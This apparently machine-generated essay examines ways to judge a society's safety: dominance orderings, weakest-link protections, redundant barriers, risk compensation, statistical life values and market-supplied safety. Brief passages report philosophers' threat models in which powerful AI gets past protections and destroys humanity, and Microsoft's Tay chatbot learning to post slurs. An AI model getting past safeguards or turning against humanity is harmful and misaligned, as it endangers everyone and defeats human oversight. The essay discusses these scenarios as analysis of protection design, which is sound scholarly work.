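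### Comparing societies without a total

These questions don't need to be settled if one society does better in every respect, because it is then safer whatever weights, denominators or views about catastrophe one adopts. This suggests a rule called *dominance*, under which one society is safer than another if nobody in it is worse protected against anything and somebody is better protected against something. It extends the cautious rule for comparing countries hazard by hazard to the people within them, and it doesn't require anyone to convert burns into an equivalent number of bankruptcies or disability-adjusted life years.

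Gajdos and colleagues describe a city that can build a levee to keep one neighbourhood completely dry, or a longer system of levees that makes floods less likely everywhere. If neither plan pushes water onto anyone else, both dominate doing nothing. But neither dominates the other, because the first protects that neighbourhood better and the second protects the others better.

The rule is harder to apply to two different countries, because they have different residents. One way is to rank each country's residents from worst protected to best and compare the people at each rank. This ignores who they are, which seems fair, but if the populations differ in size, the comparison has to use percentiles instead of individuals.

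Dominance gives a *partial ordering*, which ranks some pairs and leaves others undecided. An undecided pair isn't a tie. If two countries were equally safe, a slight improvement in one country's fire protection would make it the safer of the two. But if the first country has fewer fires and the second has less crime, the same slight improvement leaves the comparison undecided.

In the village example, dominance cannot rank A against B, because the known victim in B would be better off in A but the other 999 people would be worse off. It also ranks neither A nor C above the other, because everyone has the same risk in both, unless the risk of a catastrophe counts as a separate item. Fleurbaey describes a similar gap. Suppose a change in the climate will benefit the high latitudes and harm the low ones, or do the reverse, and nobody knows which. Each person may gain or lose, so perhaps nobody's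 prospects are worse on average, even though the distribution of well-being is certain to become much worse.

One cannot always rank two hazards by how catastrophic they are. Bernard and colleagues compare two hazards to a group of three people, both with 1.8 expected deaths. The first has a 60 per cent chance of killing one person and a 40 per cent chance of killing all three. The second has a 20 per cent chance of killing nobody, a 60 per cent chance of killing two and a 20 per cent chance of killing all three. The first is more likely to kill everyone, but the second is twice as likely to kill at least two, so neither is more catastrophic.

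A simple calculation suggests how many comparisons between countries dominance would leave undecided. Suppose that two countries never tie on a hazard, and that each is equally likely to do better on any given hazard, whatever happens on the others. With *k* hazards, the chance that one country does better on all of them is

2 × (1/2)^*k*

The rule would rank 1 in 4 pairs of countries with three hazards, and 1 in 512 with ten. The world's 195 or so countries make 18,915 pairs, so with ten hazards the rule would rank about 37 of them.

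Dominance would rank more pairs of real countries than this, because wealth and good government reduce many hazards at once. Suppose that in every pair the richer country has a 90 per cent chance of being safer on each hazard, again independently. The chance that it is safer on all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent, so dominance would still leave roughly two pairs in three undecided. If we compare rich residents with rich residents and poor with poor, rather than national averages, there are 20 comparisons. With the same 90 per cent chance on each, dominance would rank only about 12 per cent of the pairs.

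## How separate protections combine

A city that adds a protection and keeps all its existing ones may not become safer, contrary to the rule of dominance. The new protection may do nothing until somebody strengthens another one, and it may weaken the others.

### Sums, weakest links and best shots

In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that the amount of a public good, which everyone shares, isn't always the sum of what people contribute. His main example, which Brooks retells in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, is a low-lying island called Anarchia where each owner builds a dike along their own stretch of coast. The sea comes in over the lowest dike and floods everyone.

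Suppose an island is protected by three sections of dike, 2, 3 and 5 metres high. If the owner of the highest section adds a metre, the dikes' combined height increases, but a flood of 2.1 metres will still cover the island. Adding that metre to the lowest section instead would keep out any flood up to 3 metres.

| What counts | Now | One metre added to the highest section | One metre added to the lowest section |
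|---|---|---|---|
| The sum | 10 | 11 | 11 |
| The lowest (weakest link) | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| The highest (best shot) | 5 | 6 | 5 |

The last row would apply if the three dikes stood one behind another around the same town, because the sea would have to get over the highest one to flood it.

Real protections follow all three patterns. The Richmond Fed, a regional branch of the American central bank, explains that cuts in greenhouse gases are a sum because a tonne does the same damage wherever it comes from. Deflecting an asteroid is a best shot, since one successful mission protects every country. Quarantine is a weakest link if a single port with lax checks can let an infection into the country.

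Large societies may do worse than small ones at weakest-link protection, which is only as good as the least effort anyone makes. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* considers people who differ in how burdensome they find effort and who each decide independently how much to make. When protection depends on total effort, the person who finds effort least burdensome does the work and the others leave it to them. In the weakest-link case, the person who finds it most burdensome sets the level, and nobody gains by doing more. Adding people tends to bring in some who find effort easier, and some who find it harder, than anyone already there, so reliability rises in the first case and falls in the second.

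Brooks objects that the island isn't a true weakest link, because an owner can wall in her own land on every side and stay dry whatever the neighbours do. Ships have internal bulkheads for a similar reason. If two people each own half of a square island, the first owner needs walls equal in length to three of its sides. The second can share her inner wall and needs only two more, so protecting the halves separately takes five sides' worth of wall, while a joint sea wall would take four.

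There are also cases in between. Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, a correction to his original paper, ranks the contributions from smallest to largest and gives each a weight:

protection = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *w*₃*x*₃

Weights of 1, 1 and 1 give the sum, and weights of 1, 0 and 0 give the weakest link. If the island had some inner walls, so that a breach flooded only part of it, the weights might be 1, 0.5 and 0.25. Its protection would then be 2 + 1.5 + 1.25 = 4.75. Raising the lowest section by a metre would add 1 to this total, but raising the highest by a metre would add only 0.25.

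### Backup barriers

Engineers call a barrier redundant when it does the same job as another barrier in case that one fails. Suppose two barriers each fail once in every 100 times they are needed. If they fail independently, they fail together once in every 10,000 times.

Now suppose that a tenth of each barrier's failures have a cause that strikes both at once, such as a power cut or a mistake in the manual. The chance that both fail is then

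(0.1 × 0.01) + (0.9 × 0.01)² = 0.001 + 0.000081 ≈ 1/925

So the pair fails almost eleven times as often as the rate calculated by simple multiplication. A third barrier with the same weakness would reduce failures only to about one in 1,000, and adding more would not improve on that. Engineers would gain more by separating the two they have. If they halved the share of failures with a common cause, the pair would fail about once in 1,700 times. At Fukushima in 2011, the tsunami flooded most of the emergency generators together, so having several of them helped much less than it should have.

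In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne apply similar reasoning to the danger that powerful AI will destroy humanity. They count four layers of protection: scientific obstacles might stop AI from becoming that powerful, governments might ban the research, the systems' goals might be harmless, or people might detect and disable dangerous systems. To estimate the chance that all four fail, they multiply the chance that the first fails by the chance that the second fails *given that the first has failed*, and so on. Using these conditional chances accounts for causes that could make several layers fail together. In the example of the two barriers, the second fails once in 100 times overall but about once in nine times when the first has failed.

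The political scientist Scott Sagan, who studies nuclear weapons accidents, has argued that redundancy can also create failures, because an extra part can itself cause an accident. At the Fermi reactor near Detroit in 1966, a metal plate that engineers had added for safety came loose and blocked the coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

Sagan also thinks that people take less care when they expect someone else to catch their mistakes. One careful inspector who misses 10 per cent of faults does better than two who rely on each other and each miss 35 per cent, because about 12 per cent of faults will get past both. Finally, he worries that organisations will treat a backup as permission to run bigger risks.

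### Drivers who feel safer

In the late 1960s the American government made carmakers fit seat belts, padded instrument panels, energy-absorbing steering columns and several other protections. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers had responded by taking more risks. He concluded that the rules had "not affected the highway death rate" (quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation*, 2023). He thought that fewer people died inside cars but more died outside them.

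To illustrate his reasoning, suppose a seat belt cuts an occupant's chance of dying in a crash by a fifth. Drivers would need to crash 25 per cent more often to cancel this benefit, since 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. If they did, about 25 per cent more pedestrians would die, because belts don't protect them. Deaths outside the car are therefore a good test of whether drivers have become more reckless.

Peltzman's evidence was weaker than his theory. According to Robertson's *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (1977), Peltzman relied on trends in published death figures and their relation to economic and other variables. A trend can mislead if something else changed at the same time as the rules. In *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* (1976), which includes a reply from Peltzman, Joksch built a trend model of pedestrian deaths to show how easily people can misuse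 such models.

Other economists then looked for the effect. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some extra risk-taking but much larger benefits from the devices. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) fitted Peltzman's model to richer data and found little or no offset.

Seat belt laws later allowed a better test, because states adopted them at different times. In *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws*, Cohen and Einav (2003) used yearly figures from every state for 1983 to 1997, when all but New Hampshire passed such a law. People may buckle up more where the roads are dangerous, which would distort a direct comparison of belt use and deaths, so they studied how the laws changed belt use and how that change affected deaths. If Peltzman was right, deaths among pedestrians and others outside the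 car should have risen with belt use, but Cohen and Einav found no significant increase. Belts reduced total deaths, though by less than the government's road safety agency had estimated.

Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, reproduced the original finding that seatbelt laws reduced occupant deaths by 4 to 6 per cent. With 22 more years of data, they estimated that laws letting the police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt reduced these deaths by 5 to 9 per cent. FORRT's *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* records this new estimate as a successful replication.

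Failing to find an offset doesn't prove there was none, and drivers may offset seat belts less than other protections. A driver soon forgets a belt, but notices better brakes at every junction and can use them to arrive sooner. People probably offset a protection more when they can feel it working and can gain something by taking more risk.

### Protections that move or create hazards

Some protections only move the danger to somebody else. If a burglar finds one house locked and robs the house next door, the lock has made its owner safer but not the street. *Ecology of Terror Defense* gives the example of a firm that moves its office to the suburbs to avoid terrorists, which changes the danger for the people who stay behind.

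Other protections create a danger that didn't exist before. Nielsen gives the example of the anthrax letters sent to American media and political offices in 2001, which killed five people. In 2008 the FBI said it believed the sender was an army biodefence scientist who had helped with the investigation, though the case never came to trial. If the FBI was right, a programme meant to protect people from anthrax gave the attacker his training and his access to it.

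Nielsen thinks this pattern is common. Defence produces experts who may turn against the people they protect, and information that attackers can use. He asks whether the overall effect of biological defence is good, but he doesn't conclude that governments should give it up, and it may have prevented far worse attacks.

If each person with access to a dangerous material has one chance in 1,000 of misusing it, a laboratory with 50 such people has about a 5 per cent chance of employing at least one who will. With 100 people, the chance is nearly 10 per cent. The additional 50 are worth having only if their work prevents more harm than the extra risk of misuse adds, which can't be determined by counting defence staff.

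### Whether early successes make a later failure worse

Three philosophers, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Safety*, argue that protections against AI accidents could do harm even when they work. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't save her in the end, so giving it to her turns a few broken bones into a probable death. Their argument about AI has four premises:

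1. AI will sooner or later have a serious failure, such as one that kills 10,000 people.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse things will be.
3. Protections make AI more powerful by the time it first fails.
4. Nobody should do something that they expect to make things worse.

It follows that nobody should provide the protections. The argument doesn't apply to sterilising scalpels, because a clean scalpel doesn't become more dangerous over time.

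The third premise is plausible for some protections. Nielsen, for instance, thinks that making AI do what users want also speeds up its development, because it makes the systems more attractive to customers. Something similar happens with floods. *Private Investment and Government Protection* says that the level of protection and the amount people invest behind it depend on each other. Suppose a river floods 100 houses once every ten years, and a levee reduces this to once every hundred years. If people then build until there are 500 houses, the expected number flooded falls from 10 a year to 5, although each flood hits five times as many houses. If they build until there are 2,000, the expected number rises to 20 a year.

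But other protections don't help the climber climb. A reader on the forum LessWrong objected to Cappelen and colleagues that the main protection some campaigners want is a halt to development, which would keep the climber at four feet. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge that handles fixed to the rock could be a good idea, since she could also grab them to slow her fall.

They illustrate a difficulty with the second premise using the example of a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and then a city of 400,000. The police can save only the village. If they do, the first successful attack kills 30,000 people instead of 2,000, but the total falls from 432,000 to 430,000. So a worse first failure doesn't always mean a worse outcome. It can if a small early failure would have prevented a large later one, and much of the argument depends on whether it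 would.

*AI Survival Stories* describes how one protection's success could keep another from being adopted. In 2030 a protection stops an AI system from destroying a small city. Because nothing terrible has happened, nobody restricts AI research, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the protection and destroys humanity. If the city had been destroyed, governments might have banned the research in time. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reply to critics that they aren't recommending that anybody cause accidents or let them happen. They want campaigners to be ready to use an accident, or a near accident, to argue for a ban.

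Suppose that preventing an accident saves 20,000 lives but also removes a 5 per cent chance that public alarm would have averted a later disaster that kills 2 million. Losing that chance adds an expected 100,000 deaths, so prevention does more harm than good. But if the research that prevented the accident also makes the later disaster 5 percentage points less likely, the two effects on the disaster cancel out, and prevention saves 20,000 lives overall. Nobody knows the real figures for AI, and publicising near accidents might provide some of the alarm without the deaths.

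Cappelen and colleagues defend the first premise by pointing out that every protection depends on fallible people and equipment, that near-perfect safety is far harder to achieve than ordinary safety, and that danger will sometimes increase faster than protection. These are good reasons to expect some risk every year, but they don't make an eventual failure certain if the risk shrinks fast enough. If it starts at 1 per cent a year and falls by a tenth each year, the chance of ever having a failure is less than 10 per cent. If it never falls below 0.1 per cent, the chance of a failure within 1,000 years is at least 63 per cent, and it keeps rising after that.

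Without certainty, the argument depends on both how bad a failure would be and how likely it is. A protection that makes failure three times as bad but a tenth as likely reduces the expected harm, though someone who cares most about avoiding the very worst outcomes might still refuse it.

### When protections add up

The protection from independent barriers can be added on a logarithmic scale, where a barrier scores one point for each factor of ten by which it reduces the accident rate. A barrier that fails once in 100 times scores 2, so two such independent barriers score 4. If both can fail from the common cause described earlier, together they score just under 3, so adding their separate scores overstates the protection.

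Even when barriers are independent, the number of accidents each one prevents depends on their order. Suppose that 10,000 accidents would happen without any barriers, and that each of two barriers stops 99% of the accidents that reach it. The first barrier prevents 9,900 accidents, and the second prevents 99 of the remaining 100. If engineers had installed them in the opposite order, these two numbers would be swapped.

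Adding up the benefits of protections works much better when the protections are unrelated. If a lifeguard in one town saves three lives a year and a guard rail on a mountain road in another saves five, together they save eight. But many of a society's protections guard against the same hazards, rely on the same power supply or change how people behave. To measure what one of these contributes, an analyst has to compare the harm the whole society would suffer with and without it, and the answer may change once another protection is in place.

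## What over-supply and under-supply mean

A town has too few or too many flood walls only relative to some standard. Analysts therefore can't tell whether the town should build a wall just from knowing how much harm it would prevent, given the town's other protections. People use several standards, and a protection that is excessive by one can be inadequate by another.

### Protection up to its price

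Economists usually judge the supply of protection by its efficiency. By this standard, a society should keep adding protection as long as the next unit is worth more than it costs. It under-supplies protection if it stops sooner and over-supplies it if it continues longer.

Suppose a county can build up to four ambulance stations, each costing $20 million over its lifetime. The county puts the first where most people live, so each later one saves fewer lives. The table uses a value of $14.2 million per life, the 2025 figure from the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), as updated in 2026.

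| Station | Expected lives saved | Value | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | $85.2 million | $20 million |
| Second | 3 | $42.6 million | $20 million |
| Third | 1.5 | $21.3 million | $20 million |
| Fourth | 0.5 | $7.1 million | $20 million |

The county should build three. A fourth would be over-supply, even though all four together would cost $80 million and save lives worth $156.2 million. So a country's protections can be worth far more than they cost in total while the most recent ones are a waste. American fire protection could be like this, even if it saves a great deal overall.

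The $14.2 million is a *value of a statistical life*, or VSL. The U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission explains in the Federal Register (2026) that a VSL represents what an individual would pay for a small reduction in the risk of dying. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $14.2 million to save, on average, one life. The life is "statistical" because nobody knows whose it is. The figure doesn't measure what anyone would pay to escape certain death.

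Economists estimate these values from surveys and from what people do. If a job with an extra 1-in-10,000 yearly risk of death pays $1,000 a year more than a similar but safer job, the workers who take it seem to value a statistical life at $10 million. This assumes they know the risk and could have had the safer job. At $10 million per life, the county's third ambulance station would be worth only $15 million, so the county should build only two stations.

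The Department of Transportation's figure was $9.1 million for 2012 and has since risen with prices and real incomes. Because people pay more for safety as they get richer, a country can go from having enough protection to having too little without anybody being in more danger. By this standard, a poor country can also have many more deaths than a rich one and still have enough protection. Many people find that offensive, since a life in the poor country matters just as much. A defender can reply that people in the poor country have other urgent needs and would be worse off if they had to buy protection at a rich country's prices instead of food.

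Age is another source of dispute. In 2024 the Commission issued guidance for testing its rules against a VSL of $26 million for children, twice the value for adults. It withdrew the guidance in February 2026. Only a handful of surveys, some of them of parents in Milan and Orlando, supported the higher value, and the value of preventing a person's death would have halved at age 18. The Federal Register notice also mentions the outcry in 2003 when the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used a lower value for people over 65.

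Agencies usually avoid these disputes by using one value for everybody, but that is also a choice. Suppose one hazard kills ten old people who would each have lived another five years, and another kills two children who would each have lived another 70. The first hazard is five times as bad if we count deaths, but the second is nearly three times as bad if we count years of life lost.

Circular A-4, the White House budget office's guidance to agencies, includes a range of values up to $10 million in 2001 dollars, or about $16 million in 2023 dollars. The office replaced the 2003 version in 2023 and, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, reinstated it in February 2025.

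The EPA has since stopped using a VSL for some of its most important rules. Bloomberg Law's *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health* (2026) reports that the agency will no longer put a monetary value on the deaths and illnesses it prevents by reducing fine particles and ozone, because it considers its past estimates too uncertain. ABC News (2026) reports that the agency's head, Lee Zeldin, told critics it would still consider lives saved when setting limits. But in a cost-benefit calculation, leaving out a benefit has the same effect as valuing it at zero. Kip Viscusi, a professor at Vanderbilt Law School who helped develop the government's method of pricing risks to life, called the use of a zero value "unprecedented", according to Carrier Management (2026).

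Uncertainty about a rule's benefits is a poor reason to value them at zero. Suppose a rule costs $300 million and prevents between 20 and 200 deaths. At $14.2 million per death prevented, its benefits are worth between $284 million and $2.84 billion. An official could reasonably hesitate because the lower figure is less than the cost, but there is no evidence that the benefits are zero.

Leaving out some benefits can change the verdict on a rule. In September 2026, the EPA repealed its limits on greenhouse gases from power plants. Those limits also reduced other pollution. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* estimates that the lost health benefits are worth more than twice what the EPA expects the repeal to save, before counting climate damage. Someone who includes those benefits will think the repeal creates an under-supply of protection, while someone who leaves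 them out could see it as correcting an over-supply.

### Protection that nobody would buy alone

Efficiency requires a different calculation when one protection covers many people at once. Paul Samuelson gave the rule for such public goods in 1954. For something people use separately, such as a bicycle helmet, each buyer compares the cost with the value to herself. For something they share, the values have to be added together:

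value to person 1 + value to person 2 + … + value to person *n* = cost of the last unit

Suppose a flood warning system would reduce the yearly risk of death by 1 in 100,000 for each of a city's million residents, and would cost $40 million a year. If each resident values this at $100 a year, the system is worth $100 million a year and saves ten expected lives, so the city should have it. But no resident will pay $40 million for something worth $100 to them, and anyone who refuses to contribute $40 will still hear the sirens if others fund the system. A $40 tax on each resident would cover the cost and leave everyone $60 better off.

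(Samuelson's condition adds up what people would pay, so it still applies where the protection itself depends on its weakest link.)

Nielsen briefly argues that collective safety is, imperfectly, a public good, so we should expect the market to under-supply it. This is the best economic argument for his claim, since it gives "under-supplied" an exact meaning and a cause. But governments won't necessarily supply the right amount, because they have to find out how much people value collective safety. People will understate that value if they expect to pay according to their answers, and overstate it if they expect others to pay.

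Adding up values can also hide individual losses. If half of the city's million residents value the warning system at $90 each and the other half, who live on a hill, value it at $10 each, the total is $50 million, and the city should still buy it for $40 million. But if each resident pays a $40 tax, those on the hill each pay $30 more than the system is worth to them. The city could charge them less if it knew who they were.

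### Too much and too little at once

Suppose a government spends $100 million on a programme that saves one life, while another programme could save a life for every $1 million. Moving the money to the second programme would save 100 people, though the one person the first programme would have saved would die. To see that this is an improvement, the government only needs to compare the two programmes in the same unit. It doesn't need to know how safe the country is, or even whether it spends too much on safety in total.

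When money is badly allocated between two programmes, whether each is over-supplied or under-supplied depends on the value of a life. If a life is worth $200 million, the government should expand both, and if it is worth $500,000, both cost too much. At any value between $1 million and $100 million, the country has too much of the more expensive protection and too little of the cheaper one. The VSLs that American agencies use fall well inside that range, so over-supply and under-supply can easily exist side by side.

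Researchers at Harvard looked for such gaps in the United States. Tengs and colleagues (1995), in *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness*, collected published estimates for 587 ways of preventing early deaths and adjusted them to make them comparable. The median cost per year of life saved was $19,000 for medical care, $48,000 for preventing injuries and $2.8 million for controlling toxic substances. Some interventions saved more money than they cost, while others cost over $10 billion per year of life. (A table that the government economist John Morrall made in the 1980s had a similar spread, from $100,000 to $72 billion per life, as the law professor Lisa Heinzerling notes in *Regulatory costs of mythic proportions*.)

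In 1996 Tengs and her supervisor, John Graham, asked what the country would gain by spending the money differently. They had national figures for 185 of the interventions and asked experts how widely each was in use. Tengs summarised the results in a report for the National Center for Policy Analysis (NCPA), an American think tank. The interventions cost $21.4 billion a year and saved 592,000 years of life. If the country had spent the same money on the most cost-effective ones, it would have saved 1.23 million years, which Tengs and Graham equated with about 60,000 more lives a year. Alternatively, it could have saved as many lives as before and been $31.1 billion a year better off. (That is more than the original budget because some of the neglected interventions pay for themselves.)

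Graham called the lost lives "statistical murder". Heinzerling (2002), in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform*, objected that the studies didn't show that regulation was responsible for them. Expanding medical care would have saved more than half of the extra lives, while moving money within the EPA's own programmes would have saved less than 2 per cent.

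Heinzerling's most damaging criticism is that the study reallocated money that perhaps nobody was spending. The 185 interventions included 90 environmental ones, of which the EPA had put only 11 into effect. Yet Tengs testified that the study had treated only 20 of the 185 as entirely unused. So it must have counted at least 59 rules that the EPA never put into effect as at least partly in use. If nobody was spending money on those rules, there was none to move to programmes that would save more lives. Tengs answered that, according to the experts, companies might have taken some of these precautions anyway. Heinzerling found this implausible, because a company that pays millions to remove a pollutant gets very little of the benefit. In a later rejoinder, she admitted that the charge had been little more than speculation in her original article, because Tengs and Graham hadn't answered her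 questions about the 79 unused controls.

She also criticised the studies for ignoring every benefit except lives saved. The omission matters most for environmental rules, which may also prevent illness and protect wildlife. Tengs had conceded in her summary that her method left out such benefits.

These objections make the total of 60,000 lives unreliable, but a single sound comparison can show that a country has its priorities wrong. In the NCPA report, Tengs compares screening black newborns for sickle cell disease, which costs $236 per year of life saved, with controlling radioactive emissions from phosphorus plants, which costs $5.4 million. The emission controls were fully in force, while a fifth of the babies went unscreened. Screening them would have cost about $45,000 and saved 192 years of life. If the emission controls could be scaled back by that amount, about three days of life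 would be lost. Even if the controls had other benefits worth a hundred times as much as the lives they saved, the screening would do far more good.

Tengs's figures also suggest that Americans were spending too much on these 185 protections as a group, and getting about half the years of life that the money could have bought. If the country had spent its $21.4 billion as well as possible, the last intervention it paid for would have cost about $600,000 per year of life saved. Tengs thought that people valued a year at a few hundred thousand dollars.

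### Rules that cost lives

Some arguments that safety is over-supplied don't put a price on life. Ralph Keeney argued in 1990 that a costly rule can kill people by making them poorer. People with less money buy older cars, put off seeing the doctor and live in worse housing. If the rule causes more deaths this way than it prevents, it is an over-supply even when judged by safety alone.

It is difficult to work out how much spending causes one death, a question that the economists James Broughel and Kip Viscusi took up in 2021. The answer depends on how much of the money people would have spent on protecting their own lives, and on how much of that spending it takes to save one life. If a rule costs the public $1 billion, people would have spent a tenth of that money on protecting their own lives, and they save one life for every $14.2 million they spend this way, then the rule would cause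 about seven deaths, or one for every $142 million it costs.

deaths caused = $1 billion × 0.1 ÷ $14.2 million ≈ 7

That is one death for every $142 million. If the rule prevents only five deaths, the public would be safer without it. But if people would have spent only 1% of the money on protecting themselves, the rule causes less than one death and is worth having on these grounds.

The usual evidence for the effect is that poor people die younger. This doesn't show how many people die when a rule makes everyone slightly poorer, because illness also causes poverty, and a poor education may lead to both. The effect also depends on who pays. A rule whose cost falls on wealthy shareholders will probably cause fewer deaths than one that raises the price of heating. By the same argument, a rule that keeps people healthy enough to work raises their incomes and so may prevent further deaths.

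Even if the argument is right, it rarely affects an economist's decision. With the numbers above, a rule must cost ten times the VSL per life saved before it does more harm than good, and an economist would reject it at a much lower cost. The argument matters more to people who refuse to weigh lives against money, because they can't dismiss it as a preference for profits.

Protections can also cause deaths more directly. If airport security becomes so slow that people drive instead, some of them will die on the road. At five deaths per billion kilometres, we would expect two deaths if a million people each drove 400 kilometres instead of flying. The extra checks would have to save more than two lives to reduce deaths overall.

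### Vision Zero

In 1997 the Swedish parliament adopted a road safety policy called Vision Zero, which aims in the long term for nobody to be killed or seriously injured in traffic. Its supporters hold that life and health may not be traded for other benefits, such as shorter journeys. They expect road designers to allow for human error, for example by putting a barrier between opposing lanes so that a driver who drifts out of lane doesn't hit anyone head-on.

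Taken literally, Vision Zero makes over-supply impossible. A country has too few protections until road deaths reach zero, and then it has enough. An efficient country would stop once preventing another death cost more than the value of a statistical life (VSL), and would have to accept the remaining deaths. People who find that repugnant have a reason to prefer Vision Zero.

But no country follows Vision Zero literally. A speed limit of 10 kilometres an hour would save many lives, but Sweden hasn't adopted one. In *Which Future?*, Nielsen describes asking a senior safety manager at a major airline what single change he would make if he had a free hand. The manager chose rear-facing seats, which are very slightly safer, but airlines don't install them because passengers hate them. Nielsen takes this as evidence of strong market demand for safety, presumably because nothing bigger was left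 to fix. The example also shows that passengers prefer comfort to a small gain in safety, a trade that Vision Zero forbids.

Vision Zero can still be useful as an aim, because an engineer who treats every death as a failure of the road may find solutions that one who accepts some deaths would miss. It also allows moving money between programmes, since that trades lives for other lives rather than for money. A Swedish minister could consistently reject a VSL and still move money from a junction where it would save one driver to a road where it would save ten.

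The standards differ most on expensive protections. The table shows what each would recommend at three prices per life saved, if every $142 million of spending causes one death.

| Standard | $1 million | $100 million | $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency, with a VSL of $14.2 million | Buy | Don't buy | Don't buy |
| Most lives from a fixed budget | Buy first | Buy if money is left | Buy last, if at all |
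| No net loss of life | Buy | Buy | Don't buy |
| Vision Zero | Buy | Buy | Buy, unless deaths away from the roads count |

All four standards favour the cheap protection, so a claim of under-supply is easiest to defend when the protection would save lives for very little money. "Over-supplied" is more ambiguous, and anyone who applies it to a protection costing $100 million per life should say which standard they mean.

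### When markets supply safety

Nielsen doesn't choose a standard, but he has a theory of what causes under-supply. He calls safety market-supplied if companies have a short- or medium-term commercial reason to provide it. In his view, markets supply safety well when a danger harms customers quickly and visibly, as a faulty toaster does, and badly when the harm is slow or hard to trace, or falls on people other than customers.

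A simple calculation supports him. If a company can spend $20 million to prevent $50 million of harm, it should do so by the standard of efficiency.

- If the harm falls on customers at once, lawsuits and lost sales might cost the company $40 million, so it fixes the problem.
- If nine-tenths of the harm falls on neighbours who can't sue, the company loses only $5 million, so it does nothing.
- If the company will have to pay for all of the harm, but not for 30 years, a discount rate of 7 per cent reduces the $50 million to about $6.6 million today. Again it does nothing.

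Economists often blame such failures on *externalities*, meaning costs that fall on people outside a transaction. Nielsen considers this an oversimplification, and the example of delayed harm suggests he is right. Smokers bear most of the harm from their own cigarettes, but for a long time they couldn't foresee it.

His main example of success is the de Havilland Comet, the first commercial jet airliner, which entered service in 1952. Three Comets broke up in mid-air, sales never recovered, and other manufacturers learned to build safer jets. In *Which Future?* he originally wrote that cracks started at the corners of the Comet's square windows and that the industry switched to rounded ones. He added a correction in March 2026, after a reader told him this was a myth based on a misreading of the accident report. De Havilland did strengthen the cabin, the windows and other openings against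 metal fatigue.

The correction reveals a gap in his theory but doesn't refute it. Customers can see that an aircraft has crashed, and they can punish the company, but they can't see why it crashed. Someone has to find out, and the answer is a public good, because every manufacturer can use it without paying. British government investigators did this for the Comet. If each company had investigated only its own crashes and kept the results secret, customers would have punished de Havilland just as severely, and its competitors might have repeated the mistake. So even aircraft safety, Nielsen's best case for the market, depends partly on crash investigation, which markets under-supply.

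Nielsen uses CFCs as an example of both success and failure, because they protected refrigerator owners from ammonia but damaged the ozone layer. He adds that commercial interests helped the treaty against CFCs. Du Pont, the world's largest producer, had begun looking for substitutes more than a decade earlier. After some hesitation it supported the switch, from which it stood to profit, and other manufacturers followed. Protecting the ozone layer was therefore non-market safety until governments agreed to restrict CFCs, and partly market-supplied afterwards. The chemistry did not change, so whether the market will supply a protection depends on the law as well as the hazard.

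Nielsen suggests using taxes in the same way, so that companies pay for the harm they cause. The government then has to put a price on the harm. By his rough figures, American officials valued the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide at $50 under Obama, less than $10 under Trump and over $200 under Biden. By those values, a technology that avoids a tonne of emissions for $100 was too expensive under Obama and Trump but well worth the cost under Biden.

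Nielsen's most disputed example is AI alignment, because he counts most of the technical work on it at the leading companies as market-supplied. In 2016 Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay, which quickly learned from Twitter users to post racial slurs and deny the Holocaust. In his account, the embarrassment helped motivate OpenAI and Anthropic to develop better training methods, such as rewarding a model for answers that people prefer.

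The example fits his theory, because anyone can see a chatbot's insults at once and blame its maker. But the same theory gives a reason to doubt that the market supplies all alignment work. A model might behave well for every customer and still help cause a disaster years later that harms mostly other people. The market gives companies little reason to prevent that, even if the technique for doing so resembles the one that stops insults. It would be better to classify alignment work by the harm it prevents than by its method. Even where companies have a commercial reason to prevent a harm, they may prevent much less of it than would be efficient.

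Commercial pressure can also work against a protection. The Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation, trained a biological model called Evo 2 on the DNA of about 128,000 genomes, but left out viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants. As a result, the model is very bad at generating viruses that infect people. Nielsen thinks others could almost certainly undo this quickly by training the model on the missing viruses. Companies that develop gene therapies have a good reason to do so because they use such viruses to deliver treatments.

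Governments won't necessarily supply a protection that companies fail to supply. Nielsen observes that humanity has responded best to the threats it expected to be worst, such as nuclear war and the loss of the ozone layer. But what people expect depends on what they notice. A drug regulator that approves a harmful drug will face angry families, while patients who die because it delayed a good one may never know that the drug could have saved them. Suppose a new drug would save 1,000 people a year and kill ten. Delaying it for a year would lead to 990 more deaths than approving it, but an official who thinks about blame will worry more about the ten people the drug would kill.

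Protection against rare disasters tends to be under-supplied. If a severe pandemic has a 1-in-50 chance of starting each year, a health minister who serves for five years has about a 10 per cent chance of facing one. She probably won't need the vaccine factories she pays for while in office, whereas voters would notice new hospitals built with the same money. The same ministry can therefore demand too many drug trials and keep too few vaccine factories, even if nobody in it is careless about safety.

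## What accident and war records show about how safe a society is

Most health ministers leave office without facing a severe pandemic, so their records look equally good whether or not they paid for vaccine factories. This makes safety hard to study, because people mostly record its failures.

In 1987 the organisational psychologist Karl Weick called reliability a "dynamic non-event", and safety researchers took up the phrase. *HRO and RE* (Haavik, Antonsen and colleagues, 2019) explains that safety is dynamic because people keep making small corrections, such as moving one aircraft out of another's way. It is a non-event because when the corrections work, nothing happens that calls for attention.

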